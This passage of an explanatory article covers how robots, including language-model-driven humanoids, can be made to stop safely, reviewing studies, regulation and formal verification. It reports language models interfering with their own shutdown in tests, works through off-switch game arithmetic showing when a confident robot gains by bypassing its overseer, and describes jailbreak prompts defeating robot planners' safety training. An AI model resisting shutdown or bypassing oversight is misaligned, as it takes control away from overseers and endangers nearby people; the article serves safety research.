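| Carrying a box | finish the step, put the box on the floor, then sit |
| Sliding a box onto the shelf | push it fully onto the shelf, let go, step back, then sit |

In the last row, the robot briefly continues its task after an operator tells it to stop. This is sensible if the operator only wants to end the shift, since a box left half on the shelf could fall on someone, but dangerous if the operator has just seen a colleague's hand between the box and the shelf. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, and adds that a safe action can still be unauthorised. The table therefore needs a column for each reason to stop, although each new column adds cells that somebody could forget to fill in.

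Factories can build on existing standards. PackML, a standard state model for packaging machines, has separate commands for holding, stopping and aborting, and ISA-88 provides similar commands for batch processes such as mixing chemicals. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check whether these exits cover every phase, to withdraw permission at random points during tests, to compare the robot's behaviour with the approved exit, and to record how long the command takes to reach the motors.

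Random tests can miss a short phase, such as the instant when the box touches both the hand and the shelf. A model checker could try the command at every step of a model. Neither method ensures that the real robot correctly identifies which phase it is in. Cruise's software had different responses for different collisions, but it selected the wrong one because it had misclassified the collision.

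### What EU law will require from 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. Cars come under separate EU rules, but the regulation covers factory and warehouse robots, including humanoids. Its provisions on stopping leave room for machines that cannot just switch off:

- An ordinary stop control must bring the machine safely to a complete stop, after which the power to the motors must go off. If the machine has to keep its power on for operational reasons, it must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.
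- An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must trigger protective movements or allow them.
- Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function, through which a person can monitor it remotely. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

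The first two largely carry over from the directive, and they suit legged robots well. A humanoid may stand still with its power on, but its balance software then maintains the stopped condition. The manufacturer should therefore treat that software as part of the safety system. A fall is an additional risk, and kneeling can count as a protective movement.

The supervisory function is new, and the regulation forbids autonomous mobile machinery to operate while that function is inactive. A humanoid that loses its connection to the supervisor halfway up a staircase therefore has to stop working, but it cannot safely sit down or cut its power there. The regulation leaves the manufacturer to work out which movements the robot may still make and where they should end.

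## Robots driven by language models, 2022 to 2026

A person standing next to a humanoid is more likely to shout "stop" than to look for a button, and in a growing number of robots a language model receives that command. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to choose among a robot's ready-made skills. In 2023, Google's RT-2 output arm movements in the same format as text, so a single network could turn a camera image and an instruction directly into motion. Engineers call such a network a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

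In the delivery robot's table, the cell for a stop command during a lift was blank, and a tool could find it. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no such table and produces a movement for every combination of image and sentence, including those nobody anticipated, so a tool cannot search it for commands that have no response. "Stop" is one more piece of text, and it works only if training has made stillness the likely output.

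*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training does little to teach a robot when not to act. The network learns from demonstrations that begin with an instruction and end when the task is complete, and some developers delete the moments when the robot is not moving. The training data therefore contains no examples in which the right response is to hold still.

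### Robots that start without an instruction

Jang and colleagues tested six trained models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each model ran from the same 200 starting states, and only the instruction changed. A robot counted as holding still if its arm stayed within 5 centimetres of where it began, touched nothing and completed no task.

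When the instruction was empty, none of the six models ever kept the robot still, and five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of the runs. Two models also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", and completed some task in 61% and 73% of those runs. The instruction influenced which task the robot did but not whether it moved.

The team tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Runs without a real task in which the robot held still | Effect on real tasks |
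|---|---|---|
| Begin every instruction with "if no task is given do not move" | 0% for all six models | one model's success fell from 75.5% to 1% |
| Compare two outputs before starting | 96% to 100% for five models, 66% to 100% for the sixth | the sixth model's success fell from 96% to 73.5% |
| Train one model to hold still when there is no task | 1% to 100%, depending on the training run and the input | little change |

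The second remedy works best because ordinary code makes the decision. Before the robot starts, the code runs the model twice on the same image, once with the real instruction and once with an empty one. If the model outputs nearly the same movement both times, the instruction has made no difference, and the code holds the arm still. But the code makes this comparison only once, so it cannot respond to a stop command that arrives later.

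The retrained models never completed a task when the instruction was empty or meaningless, though their arms drifted more than 5 centimetres in many runs. When an instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, they always moved, and they completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs. They had learned to recognise text that does not look like a task, which is easier than recognising a task the robot cannot do.

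### A stop command in the middle of a task

Few researchers have tested whether a language-driven robot stops once it is moving. The most direct test is in *DeRail* (2026). The researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, extra training with 100 examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the correct output was no arm movement. In simulation, the model then began each of ten tasks. After 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps, the researchers changed the instruction to "remain still" and discarded any movements the model had already planned. These are the averages for the 50 runs, at 20 steps a second:

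| Time after the command | Path travelled by the gripper | Distance from where it was at the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7.9 cm | 7.1 cm |
| 2.5 seconds | 20.4 cm | 12.7 cm |
| 5 seconds | 41.3 cm | 23.2 cm |

After five seconds, the gripper was at least 10 centimetres away in every run, so the movement was more than a tremor.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests why. With the arm already partway to a bowl and the instruction changed to "remain still", OpenVLA-OFT picked up the bowl in all 20 runs. When the researchers blacked out everything except the robot and the bowl, it still did so in 17. When they hid the robot in one camera's view and froze the other view, it never did. In the training demonstrations, an image of a gripper close to a bowl is almost always followed by a grasp, and that association overrode the instruction. This is a problem for stop commands, because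 people need them most when the robot is about to touch something.

*DeRail* also proposes a fix for robots that have to change tasks midway. The software compares the movement for the new instruction with that for a competing task and exaggerates the difference. On one benchmark, this raised a model's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6%, which is a large improvement but still too low for a stop button.

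In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took complete demonstrations of a task they wanted to prohibit, replaced every movement with a command to hold the arm still and keep the gripper as it was, and retrained the model on the result. In simulation, the original model began the task and the retrained one took over partway through. The retrained model completed the prohibited task in 1.3% of runs, compared with 99.7% for the original, and dropped nothing. It still succeeded 97% and 93% of the time on two sets of permitted tasks.

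Liu and colleagues also show that easier tests can be misleading. Some models trained by other methods not to turn on the stove left it off when they started from the beginning, but turned it on in nearly every run when they took over midway. Others failed to complete a bottle-placing task because they dropped the bottle. A test that recorded only whether the robot completed the task would count the drop as a success, because the bottle was never placed.

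Their results show that a network can learn to hold still mid-task. But this network learned to do so only for one task the researchers chose in advance, and an operator cannot trigger the response during a permitted task. Training a network to obey a general stop command would probably require examples of stopping at every stage of every task.

### Putting the handler back

The alternative is to use the language model only to recognise the command. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this on a real humanoid, the Fourier GR2. The robot runs two copies of the model, one carrying out the task and the other listening. If a user says "Stop!", the listening copy should begin its reply with a halt marker. When ordinary code detects the marker, it ends the loop that generates movements and sends the robot a halt command.

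The team trained the model on recordings of tasks, with a stop request inserted at random points. The model never responded correctly to such requests before this training and always did afterwards. All 30 emergency stops on the robot succeeded.

Engineers can verify the code that reacts to the marker like any other handler. Only the recognition of the command still depends on training. Thirty successes in 30 trials are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. When the team instead asked the robot to switch tasks, it failed in 2 of 30 trials because the model treated the new command as conversation and only replied to it. If the model misread a stop command in the same way, the robot might say "okay" and keep moving.

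Delay matters too. VITA-E's spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average. If a stop command took as long to take effect, an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel more than a metre in that time.

When ordinary code handles interruptions, designers can also once again use a table that lists how each skill may be interrupted. *CIRRA* (2026) gives each skill of a Unitree G1 humanoid one of three labels: interrupt immediately, interrupt at the next safe point, or finish first. Walking always has the first label. In 125 trials, the researchers measured, among other things, whether interruptions came when the label allowed. A compiler could reject any skill without a label. "Finish first" is reasonable for a change of plan, since letting go at the wrong moment can drop an object, but an emergency stop has to override it.

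*Tripwire* (2026) lets the language model write its own interrupts as code that monitors chosen cameras while an action runs. If the model supplies empty code, the system restores a default. This fallback is sensible, but nobody can review code the robot writes during the job.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HODAgent*, describe another humanoid system that listens while it moves, so a user can redirect or stop it. They write that their evidence does not establish a hard real-time guarantee, and they leave safety to the robot's lower-level control software. They are right to leave it there, because a spoken stop is convenient but the robot also needs a stop that does not depend on a language model.

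### Checking a plan before the robot runs it

Formal methods are easier to apply when the language model outputs a plan instead of movements. The plan is a list of calls to ordinary functions, such as `goto(kitchen)`, and a program can check the list before the robot acts. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) enforced constraints on such robots using temporal logic, a notation that includes □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually").

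Someone still had to write those constraints for each place where the robot worked. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, generates them automatically:

1. The designer writes general rules in English. The main experiments used three: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.
2. The robot's mapping software keeps a graph of places and of the objects and people at each one.
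3. A second language model reads the rules and the graph and writes temporal-logic formulas. It never receives the user's words, so a user cannot talk it out of a rule.
4. A program joins the formulas with "and" and turns them into an automaton, a state machine that reads the plan one action at a time.
5. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard rejects it.

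In one test, the graph showed people at a place called `ground_21`. From the rule about harm, the second model produced

□ ¬goto(ground_21)

which means that the robot must never go there (¬ means "not"). An attacker had meanwhile manipulated the planner into proposing a harmful plan with two actions. The automaton for this formula needs only two states:

| Action | State afterwards | Accepting? |
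|---|---|---|
| before the plan starts | no violation | yes |
| `goto(ground_21)` | violation | no |
| `explore_region(ground_21)` | violation | no |

No action leads out of the violation state, so the plan ends there and RoboGuard rejects it.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this check works for any plan, regardless of how the planner produced it. As they acknowledge, the theorem guarantees safety only as the formulas define it. A language model generates those formulas, and three in this example are worth examining.

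- The first formula prohibits the command `goto(ground_21)`, not the robot's presence at `ground_21`. Exploring a region or inspecting an object there also involves driving to it. Read literally, the formula would allow a plan that consisted only of the second action. The check is sound only if the software first works out every place that each action takes the robot.
- Another formula should keep the robot from blocking a doorway: □(goto(doorway_1) → ◇ ¬goto(doorway_1)). The model's explanation was that the robot must leave immediately. But the formula is satisfied as soon as any later action is something other than `goto(doorway_1)`. A robot that drove into the doorway and answered a question from there would satisfy it while still blocking the way.
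- A third formula prohibits going to `construction_1`, while the scene's description and another formula call the construction site `construction_area_1`. If these are the same place, the third formula is vacuous, because no plan can contain a place that is not in the graph. The other formula happened to cover the site.

None of these affected the verdict on this plan, and RoboGuard did well overall. The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful request, each in ten wordings and three environments, for 210 evaluations per attack.

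| Request | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, stated openly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, with a prompt designed to defeat the planner's safety training | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmful, from an attacker who can see RoboGuard's internal state | not applicable | 5.2% |
| Harmless | 100% | 100% |

In a test with 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack from 100% to 0%.

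According to Ravichandran and colleagues, the failures occurred when the second model did not write the right formulas. It might not, for example, identify a hammer as a possible weapon. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 12.8% without it. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because it writes no formula for a person the mapping software has missed.

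The perfect score on harmless requests is less impressive than it looks, because most were tasks like finding a chair or inspecting a plant. A robot that had to hand a parcel to someone at `ground_21` would break the first formula every time.

RoboGuard approves or rejects plans before they begin, and it checks again as the map changes. When the real robot found a person during a search, a new formula stopped it from approaching. But a language model must read the map and reason about it to produce each new set of formulas, so RoboGuard cannot replace a runtime monitor that brakes within a fraction of a second. An operator's stop command should also bypass RoboGuard, because the robot must stop even where halting breaks a rule, such as in a doorway.

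### When the controller can reach the switch

A proof about a runtime monitor holds only if the main controller cannot tamper with the stop path. A network that only outputs arm movements has little opportunity to do this, but a language model that can write and run programs on the robot's computer may be able to. The proof then depends on how well the stop path is isolated from the model.

Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that one of thirteen models accounted for most of the interference in a prominent study. The engineering solution is to isolate the shutdown code from the language model, as is already necessary for runtime monitors.

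More theoretical research studies when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, describes a robot that shares its human overseer's goals but is unsure what they are. The robot can switch itself off, propose an action and let the overseer decide, or act without giving the overseer a chance to intervene.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 40% chance of causing a loss of 20. The robot can expect the following:

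- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to an overseer who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the overseer blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain of the gain, it can expect 10 whether it acts or defers, so it has no reason to prefer deferring. Overseers also make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the incentive to defer as

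Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action, π(U) is the probability that the overseer allows it, and E means the expected value. In the example with a perfect overseer, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6.

If the overseer makes the wrong decision one time in ten, a robot that is 60% confident should still defer, which yields 4.6. At 97% confidence, deferring yields about 8.7 and acting yields 9.1, so the robot does better by bypassing the overseer. With these numbers, the change comes at about 95%. The formula uses the robot's confidence whether or not it is justified, so a robot that is 97% sure and wrong will bypass the overseer too. A robot that keeps learning about its overseer's wishes will also tend to become more certain, which gives it less reason to defer.

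*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, with the machine repeatedly choosing between acting and asking. The incentive to ask comes from the rewards the machine learns from rather than from built-in uncertainty. This removes one weak assumption but depends on someone setting the rewards correctly.

These games describe a machine that calculates the consequences of being stopped. The VLA that kept reaching for the bowl made no such calculation, so making it less certain about human wishes would not have helped. For an emergency stop, cutting the power is safer than relying on the machine to calculate that it should allow the stop.

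### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying formal guarantees to AI systems far more capable than today's robots. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It need not be complete, but it should cover every effect that matters for safety and, where possible, err on the side of caution.
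- A safety specification states what must hold in that world.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This can be a proof or a limit on a probability.

In Jackson's terms, the world model supplies E, the assumptions about the world, and the safety specification is R, the requirement. For the delivery robot, the world model would include the platform's motor, brake and load. The specification might state that, after a stop command, the platform may move more than 2 centimetres in at most one of every million stops. The verifier would have to derive that limit from the model.

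RoboGuard's map, formulas and automaton are small-scale versions of the three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI. Only the automaton comes with a proof, and most of the dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI concerns the parts that correspond to the map and the formulas.

### The critics and the replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from a supporter, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology provide no complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. He adds that engineers who use formal verification have known about such limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that its advocates in AI safety mostly dismiss them.

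Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that some proposals would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that scientists do not yet know what much of the body's RNA does. He welcomes using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

A critic commenting on the supporter's reply asks how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. This is a harder version of the problem of defining a pedestrian in a formula, which nobody can do.

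Agustin Martinez Suñé, a supporter of the approach, objects to Dickson's description of it as a promise of zero failures. The specification can include probabilities, and the aim is a quantifiable failure rate. The correction is fair, but the main difficulty remains because a probability is only as good as the model behind it. If the delivery robot's model assumes that the brake slips once in a million stops, but a worn brake slips once in a thousand, the calculated risk is a thousand times too low.

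Some supporters also cite Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that any safety property a system has must be provable. The theorem shows that whatever follows logically from a set of axioms can be proved from them, but Dickson doubts that the axioms are true of a particular brake, and the theorem does not show that they are.

Another reply is that circumstances have changed. Attackers will become more capable, so informal assurance will no longer be enough, and AI can do much of the work of writing proofs. AI-written proofs already support the second point. But making proofs easier to produce helps least with the objection about models of the world. The critics are right about biology and psychology, at least for now. The supporters have a stronger case for systems whose surroundings people have built and measured, such as a metro line or a lift, and an even stronger one for software. Even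 a commenter who dismissed most of the plan as premature thought its goal of improving software security was worth keeping.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety by design as a research area but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that machines could learn and correct such models themselves as they go, in a form that tools can analyse. The paper cites earlier work that measures how far a learned model differs from its environment, but its combined system is still a proposal.

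### What the British programme has delivered

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA originally planned for a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed, but stopped selecting that team shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, it explained that successive commercial models had improved so quickly that it expected many of those capabilities to arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025).

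The programme instead expanded its work on tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In 2026, as Dalrymple was handing over the leadership, ARIA promised on its *Safeguarded AI* page to turn these tools into open infrastructure and named cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. The agency's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had earlier helped run the DARPA programme that protected a drone and a helicopter from hackers.

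ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. Physical systems remain among its goals, and its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* mentions balancing the electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials.

So far the programme has mainly produced tools, a revised plan and new grants. Its nearest applications are in computing, where the critics' objections are weakest. One stated aim of the new projects is to contain AI agents. Every stop path in a robot driven by a language model relies on the assumption that the model cannot change the code that stops the robot, and a formally verified barrier around the model would support that assumption.
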